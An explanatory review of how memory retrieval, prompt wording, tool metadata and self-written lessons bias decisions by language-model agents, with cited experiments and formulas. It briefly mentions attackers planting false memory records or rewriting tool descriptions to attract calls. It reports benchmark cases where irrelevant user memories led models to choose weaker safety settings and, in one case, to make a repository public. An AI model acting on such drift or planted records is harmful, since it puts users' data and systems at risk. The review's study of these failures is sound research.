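# Systematic errors in language-model agents: memory, prompts and feedback

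## What is a systematic error in a language-model agent?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. An agent is such a model run in a loop. It reads its inputs, chooses an action, usually a call to another piece of software (a tool), receives the result, and repeats these steps until the task ends. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Coding assistants and customer-support systems already work this way, and engineers are trying out agents that run parts of mobile networks.

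A systematic error, or bias, is a deviation that keeps the same direction from one decision to the next. Before each decision, the model in a language-model agent reads a text called the context, which contains the instructions, any memories fetched from storage, messages from other agents and a record of the agent's earlier steps. The context is the model's only source of information about the case at hand, so a fault in it can repeatedly push decisions in the same direction. Some of what the agent writes becomes part of its later contexts, so the error can recur and sometimes grow.

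### One turn of the loop

A hypothetical agent sends out a company's invoices every night and can use either of two tools, which cost the same. One has succeeded in 85% of its past runs and the other in 60%. The example follows the design of *Lessons from Luck*, for which Nakayashiki (2026) built 256 synthetic cases where one tool had succeeded in 80–93% of its recorded runs and the other in 50–70%. The right policy is to call the better tool every night, including the night after it fails, because a tool with an 85% success rate still fails about one night in seven. One night's work has six steps, and bias can enter at nearly all of them.

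1. Retrieve records. The agent's software searches the memory store, a set of records kept outside the model and carried from one task to the next. It gives each record a retrieval score, often a measure of how closely the record resembles the present task, and takes the few that score highest. If failures score higher than successes, the agent reads about failures more often than they happened.
2. Assemble the context. The software joins the instructions, the two tool descriptions, the retrieved records and any messages into a single text. One tool has to come first in the list, and somebody has to choose the words.
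3. Decide. The model reads the context and names a tool. Its training may have left it with leanings of its own.
4. Act. The tool runs and returns a success or an error, which on any one night is partly luck.
5. Receive a score. A test, a user, the agent itself or a second model grades the night's work. A lenient grader will pass bad nights along with the good ones.
6. Write to memory. The software stores the episode (the completed task with its actions and outcome) or a lesson, a piece of advice that the model writes from it. After one unlucky night the lesson may be to avoid the better tool, and tomorrow's search may fetch it.

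Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the same cycle into two lines:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The model π produces the action aₜ from the current input xₜ, the goals gₜ and what the reading function R fetches from memory Mₜ. The writing function U then produces the next memory state from the old one, the input, the action, the feedback oₜ and any reward-like signal rₜ. Because decisions affect what is stored in memory, which in turn affects later decisions, one bad write can spoil many later steps, in Du's account.

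An agent without a memory store has a shorter version of the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that after each tool call, the software behind OpenAI's coding agent appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, so each new prompt begins with the old one. The prompt also includes messages and tool calls from earlier turns. When the text grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary.

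Steps 2 and 3 already allow a strong preference unrelated to merit. In August and September 2026, Li, Qiao and Gao offered models from five companies pairs of tools that did the same thing (*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, 2026). When the tools for placing an order differed only in name, all five models chose the first-listed tool in 92–100% of trials. In an e-mail task, renaming one input field from "to" to "recipient_id" reduced the renamed tool's share of choices to 1–10%. But when the user asked to copy in another recipient and only one tool had a field for that, every model chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. The experimenters had turned extended reasoning off or set it to the minimum, so the figures may overstate the bias in models that reason at greater length. Still, the results suggest looking for bias in choices that the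 request leaves open. Anthropic's engineers report a related problem in practice, and list overlapping tool sets with no clear right choice among the most common failures they see.

This bias is hard to remove with instructions. *BiasBusters* (2025), an earlier test with interchangeable tools, found that rewording the system prompt (the standing instructions) changed which tools benefited from the bias but did not remove it.

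### Systematic and random error

In the order-placing test neither tool was wrong, so a habit of taking the first one caused no errors. The same habit causes errors when the worse invoice tool is listed first. Bias has meaning only relative to a target, which is why *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) restricts its measurements to tasks with a well-defined right answer.

Suppose that the invoice agent estimates the better tool's success rate from whatever it has retrieved. The true value is 0.85. Its estimates centre on 0.75, a bias of 0.1, and scatter around that centre with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each estimate is then the truth, plus a fixed shift, plus a random part that differs from one estimate to the next. Averaging n estimates leaves the shift where it was. The random parts, if they are independent, partly cancel, and their variance falls to 1/n of its former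 size:

mean squared error = bias² + variance/n

For a single estimate this comes to 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and the square root, the typical size of the error, is 0.32. For the average of 100 estimates it comes to 0.01 + 0.0009 = 0.0109, with a square root of 0.10. The extra 99 estimates remove nearly all of the scatter and none of the bias. The two parts are equal at n = 9, and more repetition after that reduces the error only slightly. The error of the average is larger than these figures if all the estimates draw on the same few records, because their random parts then move together and cancel less.

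Whether a biased estimate leads to a wrong choice depends on the gap between the options. Suppose an agent's estimates of a tool's success rate average 0.75, but the true rate is above 0.80. The agent still correctly chooses this tool over one it estimates at 0.60. If the other tool's true rate is 0.80 and the agent estimates it correctly, the agent chooses the worse tool, and averaging more estimates makes it do so more consistently.

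Hägele and colleagues measured how much of the error in real models is systematic. Using models from 2025, they put each science question, software repair and safety questionnaire item to a fixed model at least 30 times. They then split the model's error into bias (a steady tendency towards a particular wrong answer) and variance (inconsistency). Variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned for longer and took more actions, and combining several answers reduced that share. Taken at face value, this means bias is less of a concern than inconsistency in long tasks.

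There are two reasons not to take it quite at face value. First, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) shows in a re-analysis that whenever the most common answer is correct, the bias term vanishes and all the remaining error on that question counts as variance. If the invoice agent reads a misleading lesson every night and picks the worse tool one night in ten, but never does so without the lesson, the measure records pure variance because the agent's most common choice is right. Yet the lesson has moved the agent in one direction only, causing about 36 bad choices over a year. A majority vote among several answers each night would fix this, but an agent that acts on its first answer has no such vote. Second, no memory passed between the repeated samples, so a bias that builds up across episodes could not have appeared.

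A more direct way to detect a bias in one direction is to run the same task with irrelevant content of equal length in place of the suspected cause, then compare how often the agent makes each choice. Nakayashiki did something close to this, giving some sessions a lesson from the previous run and others a true but irrelevant fact in the same format. The difference in how often the two groups name the worse tool is the bias that the lesson adds, whether or not the majority choice changes.

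### Three sources, and why a mobile network shows them well

*A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) traces agents' biases to three sources. The first is how the system retrieves and ranks memories (step 1 in the invoice agent example). The second is how prompts and messages from other agents influence the model before it decides (steps 2 and 3). The third is how reward or trust signals add up across episodes (steps 5 and 6). In the example, these signals are the scores that mark a past run as good or a tool as dependable.

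The tutorial's setting is the planned sixth generation of mobile networks, where agents would divide radio bandwidth and computing power among services. It suits the study of systematic errors because the agents decide often and their targets are numerical. In one simulation, two agents divide 60 MHz of bandwidth between a broadband service, which tolerates delays of up to 50 milliseconds, and a low-delay service with a limit of 10 milliseconds, while both agents try to save energy. If an agent always asks for slightly too much bandwidth, the excess is visible in the energy figures, whereas the same habit in an office assistant might be mistaken for caution. A controller that decides once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, and averaging over them does not remove a consistent error.

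The evidence from this setting has limits. Both of the tutorial's experiments, one on first offers in a negotiation and one on a memory rescored to bring back past failures, ran in simulation. The language model in the first took about a second to answer, which is fast enough for a network's slower control loops but not for its fastest. When there are several targets at once, a deviation counts as an error only after someone has decided how much delay to accept for a given saving in energy. Chergui and colleagues give the prompt "maximize throughput at all costs" as an example of bias because it can lead an agent to ignore delay and fairness, but if the operator meant the prompt literally, the agent is following its instructions.

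The three sources also leave out the model itself. The tutorial's introduction lists training data as another entry point, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traced such biases mainly to pretraining, the first and longest phase of a model's training. This is compatible with the three sources if training gives the model a tendency that the context triggers. An operator can rarely retrain the model but can nearly always change its input, which is a practical reason to concentrate on memories, prompts and scores.

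The systematic errors discussed here arise when everyone involved is honest and the software works as designed. An attacker can use the same channels deliberately, for example by planting a false record in a memory store or rewriting a tool's description so that agents call it more often.

### Fourteen names borrowed from psychology

Chergui and colleagues sort the resulting errors under 14 labels, most of them familiar from research on human judgement. The table groups them by where each mainly enters. This grouping is looser than the one in their tutorial, which lists several affected components for nearly every label.

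| Label | Pattern in the agent's behaviour | Main point of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Uses evidence for its current hypothesis, passes over the rest | Memory |
| Recency or primacy bias | Overweights the newest or the earliest observations | Memory |
| Availability heuristic | Overrates events whose records come up easily | Memory |
| Survivorship bias | Learns from successes only | Memory |
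| Anchoring | Stays close to an early number or proposal | Prompt or message |
| Framing effect | Treats "20% free" and "80% used" differently | Prompt or message |
| Suggestion bias | Follows the slant of an instruction's wording | Prompt or message |
| Groupthink or herding | Moves towards what other agents prefer | Prompt or message |
| Authority bias | Overweights a trusted source | Trust signal |
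| Halo effect | Carries trust from one task to an unrelated one | Trust signal |
| Automation bias | Acts on a tool's output without checking it | Trust signal |
| Sunk cost fallacy | Continues a failing strategy because of past investment | Weighing of options |
| Neglect of uncertainty | Treats a 60% alarm as certain | Weighing of options |
| Status quo bias | Overrates the cost of switching | Weighing of options |

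The last three labels don't fit the three sources well, because they concern how the agent compares its options more than what information reached it. The table is still useful as a checklist. For each label, the tutorial gives a formula, an example from a network and a correction, so an engineer can check which of these patterns could arise at each step of the loop.

The formulas contain no psychological terms. In the one for confirmation bias, H is a hypothesis, D is all the stored evidence, and S(D, H) is the part of the evidence that the search returns, which depends on H. The agent's confidence in H is proportional to its starting confidence multiplied by the probability, under H, of each record in S(D, H). Records that the search leaves out are missing from this product, so confidence rises if the missing records are the ones that count against H. Suppose that the invoice agent has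 no run log, only stored episodes of 17 successes and 3 failures with the better tool. After a failure it searches for "invoice tool error", and the search returns the 3 failures because their text contains similar words. The agent concludes that the tool never works, which looks like a person clinging to a belief but is caused by a text-matching rule.

Several groups that use terms from human psychology attach a warning to them. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark for such errors, uses "cognitive bias" for patterns of behaviour that resemble human ones and makes no claim about the underlying process. According to *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), similar patterns can come from training data, prompt structure, retrieval failures or the way a model uses tools. Chergui and colleagues waver, writing in one place of biases "inherited from human design" and in another of biases that feedback loops produce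 "despite the absence of human cognition".

Classic tests designed for humans do not settle the matter either. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) repeated some of them on the latest commercial models and did not find the errors reported in earlier studies. Its preferred explanation is that newer models recognise familiar puzzles from their training data. The absence of anchoring on a textbook question is therefore weak evidence about how an agent behaves when it reads its own earlier notes.

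Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, grant that human terms are often useful but argue that the assumptions behind them can limit which improvements researchers consider. The invoice agent is a small example. An engineer who diagnoses stubbornness will add an instruction to consider the other side, but this won't help because the model's context contains three failures and no successes. The engineer needs to fix the search so that it returns the successes as well.

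## How does the choice of which memories to retrieve bias a decision?

The invoice agent's context contained records of three failures and none of the seventeen successes because of the formula its software used to rank stored episodes. A memory store can hold thousands of records, but the context has room for only a few, so the ranking formula largely determines what information an agent has about its own past.

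### How the software ranks memories

Most memory stores compare texts by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, that a neural network computes from a piece of text. Texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The software computes an embedding x for each stored record and an embedding q for the present task (the query), and measures the angle between them:

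similarity(q, x) = (q · x) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖)

This is the cosine of the angle, which equals 1 when the two lists point the same way and is close to 0 when they have little in common. The software then copies the k records with the highest scores into the context, a rule known as top-k retrieval. Du counts it among the hard-coded rules for managing memory, which are predictable and easy to debug but "blind to context". The most similar record may not be the most useful. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but the search ranks stored sentences by how closely they resemble the question.

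Similarity also ignores how old a record is and how much the event mattered. Park and colleagues added both to the ranking when they built a simulated town of 25 characters, each run by a language model. The retrieval score in *Generative Agents* (2023) is a weighted sum:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity. Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the record, so it halves in about six days. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns once, when the software creates the record. The model gave 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking someone out on a date. The software rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1 and adds them with equal weight.

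The characters ran on a version of GPT-3.5 that has long since been superseded, but *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use the formula. The agents in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), which plan and attend social events, also rank their memories by a weighted score and store a model's estimate of each memory's importance.

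### What each term over-selects

Park and colleagues wanted their formula to produce believable characters, who would remember a break-up and forget breakfast. An agent that has to judge how often a tool fails also needs to remember routine events, such as the times the tool worked. The biases below follow from the formula, but Park and colleagues did not measure them.

The relevance term favours records worded like the query, as in the invoice agent's search, so it can miss the record that explains a failure. If last night's run failed because someone had changed a password, the note about the password may not mention invoices, and it would then rank below a dozen old invoice errors with other causes.

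Importance favours dramatic events. Suppose that the model rates a failed run 8 and a routine success 2, and that ratings in the store range from 1 to 10. After rescaling, these become 0.78 and 0.11, so the success needs a lead of 0.67 on the other two terms to outrank the failure. The rating never changes, so the failure keeps its advantage even after an engineer has repaired the tool. (A system can also rank records by the grades an agent gave its own work, which adds the grader's errors.)

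The name "recency" is slightly misleading, because the score depends on when a record was last retrieved, not on when the event happened. If two records are otherwise equal, but the software retrieved one yesterday and has not retrieved the other for 30 days, their recency values before rescaling are 0.89 and 0.03. The software therefore favors the first record again, and retrieving it resets its recency, so an early accident of ranking can persist for months.

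Rescaling can exaggerate these effects. If every similarity in the store lies between 0.70 and 0.75, the software stretches that range to run from 0 to 1, and a trivial difference in wording then counts as much as the difference in importance between a trivial event and a catastrophe. The top-k cut-off also distorts the selection because it excludes every memory below it, however close the scores. If five failures each score slightly higher than every success and k is 5, the model receives only the failures.

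### How selective recall distorts an estimate

The size of the resulting error is easy to work out in a simplified case. Let r(x) be the chance that a search returns record x, and suppose that the agent judges how common an event E is by its share among the records it reads. Over many searches, that share tends towards

p(E) = (sum of r(x) over records that show E) / (sum of r(x) over all records)

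A store holds 100 records, of which 10 are failures, and each failure is five times as likely to come back as each success. Then

p(failure) = (10 × 5) / (10 × 5 + 90 × 1) = 50/140 = 0.36

If an agent is five times as likely to recall each failure as each success, a tool that fails 10% of the time appears to fail 36% of the time. Only the ratio of the recall chances matters, so the result is the same whether they are 50% and 10% or 5% and 1%. More searches don't remove the error, and neither does a larger store with the same mix of records. The bias disappears when every record has the same chance of recall, as when the agent counts entries in a complete run log.

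The recall ratio multiplies the true odds of failure, here from 1:9 to 5:9. This distortion does not always change the agent's decision. The invoice agent's better tool fails on 15% of nights and the worse one on 40%. If failures of both tools are five times as easy to recall as successes, the apparent failure rates are 47% and 77%. Both are far too high, but the agent still picks the better tool. If the extra recall applies only to the better tool, perhaps because the agent has just used it and the query contains its name, the comparison becomes 47% against 40%, and the agent switches to the worse tool. In that case, any recall ratio above about 3.8 reverses the choice.

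Engineers can tilt the recall chances on purpose too, as Chergui and colleagues did when they rescored a memory to bring back past failures.

The formula is an illustration and assumes that the model takes the mix of retrieved records at face value. A real model might discount the records, or copy one and ignore the rest. How closely agents follow the records they retrieve has to be measured by experiment.

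### Agents repeat what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this on three agents. The first wrote code to answer 2,392 questions from clinicians about electronic health records. The second planned a car's path over the next three seconds in 2,000 traffic scenes. The third read measurements of network traffic in 1,200 cases and named the type of attack, if any. Each agent stored past tasks paired with what it did. For a new task, the software retrieved the pairs whose tasks were most similar (four for the health-records agent, one for driving and three for intrusion detection) and showed them to the model as worked examples.

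The experimenters started each agent with 100 or 180 records and varied only what it was allowed to add:

- With a fixed memory, the agent adds nothing.
- Under the store-everything policy, it adds every run, right or wrong.
- Under the model-checked policy, it adds a run if a language model accepts it.
- Under the answer-checked policy, it adds a run if the result agrees with the known answer, or for driving if the path comes close enough to the recorded one. This stands in for a careful human checker.

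The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right, with the number of records at the end in brackets.

| Policy | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Store everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Model-checked | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Answer-checked | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

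The health-records and driving agents did worse when they stored everything than when they used a small, fixed memory. More experience helped a great deal, but only when something filtered out the mistakes. The answer-checked row shows the results possible with an answer key, which a deployed agent usually lacks.

The intrusion column is weak evidence in this version, because fixed memory and storing everything differ by only three cases out of 1,200. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in the proceedings of ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. *最先端NLP勉強会2026* (Ida, 2026), a set of slides for a Japanese reading group, reprints the revised results. In these, the intrusion agent scores 71.5% with fixed memory, 59.9% when it stores everything and 85.4% with answer-checked records. The other two agents' scores barely changed between versions. The size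 of the effect on intrusion detection is uncertain, but checking records against answers scored highest in both versions.

The revised version also adds an artificial task in which an agent predicts the output of a hidden linear function, so the experimenters know the exact error in every record. They counted a prediction as a success if it was within 1 of the truth. They varied only the quality of the stored records, either storing everything or admitting only records with errors of up to 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 or 1.0. The success rate was 55% when everything was stored, and rose to 63%, 66%, 67% and 71% as the limit tightened.

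The more closely a retrieved task resembles the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the retrieved output. Xiong and colleagues call this pattern experience-following, and they measured both resemblances for every task. For the health-records agent, for example, they compared the questions by their embeddings and the programs with a tool for detecting plagiarised code. As the memory stores filled, the agents found closer matches, and their outputs became more similar to the retrieved ones.

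This correlation alone would not prove much. Similar tasks usually have similar right answers, so even an agent that ignored its memory would show some correlation. For stronger evidence, the experimenters reran each of the driving agent's policies with the same retrieved scenes but replaced the agent's own stored paths with the correct ones. The agent did better almost from the start, and because the retrieved scenes were the same, the improvement had to come from the content of the records. In another test, the experimenters added random noise to the paths in the starting memory. The success rate fell quickly within 500 tasks, although the agent stored nothing new.

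The noise test bears on how a random error can become systematic. A mistake in one run is random, but once the software has stored it, the record biases every later task that retrieves it in the same direction, so similar tasks come to share the same error.

### Error propagation and misaligned replay

If the agent copies a stored mistake and the software stores the copy, the next search can find two wrong records. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. In the driving experiment, the gap between the agent's own records and the corrected ones widened over time under both the store-everything and the model-checked policies. Under the answer-checked policy it narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the "correct" ones. Ida suggests this happened because the reference paths, which came from human drivers, may not be the best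 possible. Ida also notes that the agent's own records did not overtake the correct ones in the linear-function task, where the right answer is exact.

Correct records can also mislead. A stored program may have answered its own question correctly and still be a poor example for a question that only sounds similar. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay, and they found it by deleting records. Once a record had served as an example at least five times, the software averaged the results of those later tasks and removed the record if the average was poor. With answer-checked memories, these deletions raised the health-records agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7% and the intrusion agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%, while the driving agent gained less than one point. Every record the agents had added to these memories had passed the answer check, so the gains cannot come from removing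 plain mistakes.

The deleted health-records examples resembled the new questions about as much as the surviving ones did, but the agent's new programs looked little like the programs stored in the deleted examples. A search that compares only the questions can't detect this mismatch in advance. It becomes visible after the record has been used several times.

The account of this second problem is less settled than that of error propagation. The 2025 version describes records that the agent fails to follow. The abstract of the 2026 version describes the problem more broadly, as "seemingly correct executions" that can be of little value or even misleading. In the linear-function task, the same deletion rule lowered the success rate slightly, from 71.0% to 69.8%. Deletion also needs a reliable score. When a language model did the scoring, the driving agent's performance fell by three points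 and the intrusion agent's by more than seven. Ida adds that the design cannot separate failures of the search from failures of the stored record or of the model's generation. A better search might have avoided some of the misaligned examples, but the experiments did not try one.

Most of these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Xiong and colleagues repeated some of the driving tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, among the stronger models of that time, and saw the same trends. The results are weak evidence of how much a model from late 2026 would copy an example it could recognise as bad.

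### Memories that have nothing to do with the task

All of the records in these experiments were attempts at the same kind of task. Assistants also store facts about their users, such as hobbies and habits, and a search can retrieve these for a task where they are irrelevant. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in newer models. In one scenario, the user rushes through novels, and the model has to merge a large product catalogue using a tool with a setting for how carefully to check the data. With memories of the user's haste in its context, the model chose "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

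The benchmark has 105 such scenarios, three for each combination of five personal traits (impatience, thrift, minimalism, comfort with risk, and self-reliance) and seven professional fields. Each model made the same tool call with no memories about the user's habits, with five or six memories that showed the trait, and, as a neutral baseline, with equally long and detailed memories that did not.

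For every scenario, the experimenters listed the settings that affect performance, safety, security or legal compliance, and ranked each one's possible values from worst to best. The degradation rate is the share of these settings that were worse than in the matched run without memories. In one run of the catalogue task, the model checked the data less carefully and searched for duplicates less deeply but still made a backup, so the rate was two thirds.

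Across eight models released between December 2024 and March 2026, average rates ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with the trait memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with the neutral ones. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest rate and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the highest, but Sonnet 4.5 ran with its extended reasoning switched off, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking models.

These rates come from scenarios that Dabas and colleagues selected to make the drift as large as possible, so they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. A language model wrote each scenario, tried it on GPT-5.2, and revised it after reading a judge's assessment, making up to four attempts. The best-scoring attempt went into the benchmark after a human check. Before any revision, the scenarios averaged 1.86 on the judge's five-point scale, where 2 stands for minimal drift. The last round of revisions averaged 3.88. The benchmark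 shows that every model tested can fail this way and how bad the failure can get, but nobody has measured how often it happens to real users.

The scenario writer could see the tool's settings, so it could put matching words in the memories. A story about flying "economy" might make a model more likely to choose an "economy" setting elsewhere. To test how much of the effect came from such matches, the experimenters gave each scenario the memories written for another one with the same trait, and verified that the memories shared no terms with the request and no values with the tool's settings. They also tested three widely used memory systems (Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem). In these tests, a simulated user mentioned the habit in a short chat, and the memory system selected what to store and later retrieve. The table shows the degradation rates for the two models tested in every version.

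| How the memories reached the model | GPT-5.4, neutral | GPT-5.4, trait | Gemini 3.1 Pro, neutral | Gemini 3.1 Pro, trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, written for the scenario | 0.070 | 0.500 | 0.055 | 0.797 |
| In the prompt, reassigned from another scenario | 0.070 | 0.247 | 0.055 | 0.687 |
| Through Mem0 | 0.090 | 0.348 | 0.112 | 0.705 |
| Through MemPalace | 0.062 | 0.411 | 0.081 | 0.731 |
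| Through SimpleMem | 0.053 | 0.411 | 0.044 | 0.723 |

With the neutral rate subtracted, reassigned memories kept 85% of the effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% on GPT-5.4. A general sense that the user is hasty or thrifty is therefore enough to cause some drift, but matching words increase it, and for GPT-5.4 they more than double it.

The results for the three memory systems need the same caution as the rest, because the simulated user had instructions to phrase the habit so that the system would store and retrieve it. They still reveal a weakness in the software. The systems often dropped the personal context when they stored a habit, so a remark about meals became a general preference for speed. They then retrieved that preference because it superficially resembled the task, and the model no longer had the information it needed to recognize the memory as irrelevant.

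In the 21 impatience scenarios, the experimenters varied the share of memories that showed the trait and filled the remainder with neutral ones. GPT-5.4's degradation rate rose gradually from 0.07 with no trait memories to 0.31 when all the memories showed the trait. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate jumped from 0.07 to 0.88 when only a quarter of them did, and stayed there as the share increased. The recall-weighted formula above, in which a record's influence grows with its share of the context, roughly fits GPT-5.4 but fits Gemini 3.1 Pro badly. For a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, removing misleading records does little good unless nearly all of them are removed.

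### Why an irrelevant memory works like an instruction

Dabas and colleagues looked for the cause inside Llama 3.3 70B, whose internal workings are open to inspection. They filled in a tool call up to the point where the model had to supply a critical value and recorded its activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its next word. First they did this with explicit instructions to act on a trait, such as impatience, and with instructions to do the opposite. The difference between the two average activations gives a direction, v, that stands for the trait. Then they removed the instructions and measured how far the memories moved the activations along that direction:

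shift = (a_memory − a_none) · v / ‖v‖

For all five traits, the trait memories produced a larger shift than the neutral ones. Anecdotes about the user's private life affected the model much as an order did. To check that this direction mattered for the choice, the experimenters pushed the activations back along it in 66 scenarios where the memories had changed a setting, which restored the correct value in 49. With trait memories in the context, the model's attention to the memories increased, while its attention to the request and the tool's description decreased. Replacing the overlapping words with synonyms reduced the drift from 0.33 to 0.24. All these results come from one model, the one that drifted least.

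The models rarely asked the user what to do. When the experimenters let them reply freely instead of forcing a tool call, six of the seven asked for clarification in 1–11% of runs, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 32%.

Real tools also have settings that retrieved memories can bias. Dabas and colleagues had a language model scan the descriptions of 6,062 tools on 288 servers in a public registry, and it flagged 608 of them (10%). They then built scenarios for 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, again revising them to maximise the effect. GPT-5.2 drifted on 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, a set of memories led it to make a code repository public when it should have been private. The experiment used copies of the tool descriptions, so no real repository was exposed. If the same proportions held for the whole registry, about 840 tools would be susceptible and the scan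 would have missed about 330 of them, although three cases in fifty are too few for a firm estimate.

Irrelevant memories can be filtered out before the model reads them, but this works less well when relevance is harder to judge. A small language model used as a filter removed every trait memory in the benchmark, which deliberately draws a sharp line between private life and work. Dabas and colleagues then tested it on 50 harder cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories. It kept only 61% of the relevant ones and let through about 10% of the irrelevant ones. One of the harder memories records that the user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer. To recognize that this is relevant to planning meals, a filter has to infer that the user is a vegetarian.

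## What errors enter when an agent writes its own memories?

The agents that Xiong and colleagues studied stored each task with what they had done. Many systems instead store the lesson that a model draws from each episode. A lesson takes up less context than a full record and can apply to tasks that look different. But it also contains the model's interpretation of what happened, which may be wrong even when the record is accurate.

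### From a record to a lesson

ReasoningBank, a memory method from 2025, has one instruction for writing memories from successful runs and another for failed ones. The failure instruction, which Nakayashiki reprints, tells the model to work out why the run failed and then write at most three memory items. Each has a title, a sentence on when to use it and a few sentences of advice.

Working out why a run failed is often hard. An agent that fails at step 15 may have made the bad decision at step 3, as *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out. According to *Hippo* (2026), a single failed run may not show whether the plan was bad or the agent carried out a good plan badly. *Hippo*'s agents therefore attempt the same task several times and compare the results before they write any memories.

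Suppose that the invoice agent's better tool fails one night because a server is briefly unavailable. The lesson can go wrong in three ways.

An agent writing its own memories can generalise from one failure and call a tool unreliable. If the tool has succeeded in 204 of 240 logged runs, one more failure lowers its success rate from 85.0% to 84.6%. The rate would drop to another tool's 60% only after 100 failures in a row, though an engineer would suspect the tool was broken long before that.

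An agent can leave out a condition when it writes a memory. "If the first tool fails and the run allows another attempt, try the second" is good advice, but without the condition it becomes an instruction to start with the second tool. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports a real case, in which an agent's memory contained advice to call a programming interface although the agent could only use a browser.

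An agent can also treat a lucky result as skill, or an unlucky one as a mistake. The lesson-writing prompt in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) instructs the model not to draw a failure lesson just because a suitable action got an unhelpful response, or a success lesson just because an unsuitable action got a useful one.

### Lessons from an unlucky run

Nakayashiki's 256 synthetic cases isolate the effect of luck, because the experimenter assigned the outcomes. In each case, a scripted agent read a log of the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. It then called either the better tool (a good decision) or the worse one (a bad decision), and got either a success or a temporary error. A model then followed ReasoningBank's instructions to write a lesson from the run. In a fresh session, the same model read the log, the result of the last run and one memory item, and named the tool it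 would call first in the next run. Because the model could already see the log, the lesson added no evidence about the tools. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers in October 2026.

When the better tool had failed by chance and the models read a lesson written from that failure, they named the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. The rate was 0.4% when they instead read an irrelevant memory item or a lesson written from a success of the same tool. The lesson from the failure mattered only when the session also reported a failure. When the session reported that the better tool had just succeeded, models that read the same lessons named the worse tool in 0.2% of cases.

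The study's main measure subtracts whatever effect the reported failure has without a lesson:

effect = (rate after failure − rate after success, with the lesson) − (the same difference, with the irrelevant item)

This gives (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of cases where the log included a sentence stating that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points in the half where the log gave only the counts. Without that sentence, a model could reasonably suspect that last night's fault was still present, so only the 4.2-point effect is clearly an error.

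If the average effect carried over to the invoice agent, whose better tool fails on about 55 nights a year, the lessons would cause about six extra calls to the worse tool. These would lead to one or two additional failed runs a year. That is a small cost for one lesson read once, but the average covers very different models:

| Model | Standard instructions | Irrelevant item | With decision note | One instruction for both outcomes |
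|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
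| All 11 models | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The last two columns show the results of rewriting the instructions. The decision note asks the writer to judge whether the choice was sound given only what the agent knew before the outcome. The other version uses the same instruction after both successes and failures, and tells the writer to say so if nothing about the task needs to change. It reduced the average rate further, but because it combines two changes, the experiment can't show which one helped. Neither version clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The better tool stayed better in every test, so the experiment also doesn't show whether these instructions would suppress a useful lesson about a tool that had broken.

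Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant item. So although models treated bad luck as a mistake, they rarely treated good luck as skill. One possible reason is that the failure instruction assumes something went wrong and calls for a fix. Another is that the log contradicted any lesson in favour of the worse tool. An agent without such a log might be easier to mislead, but Nakayashiki did not test one.

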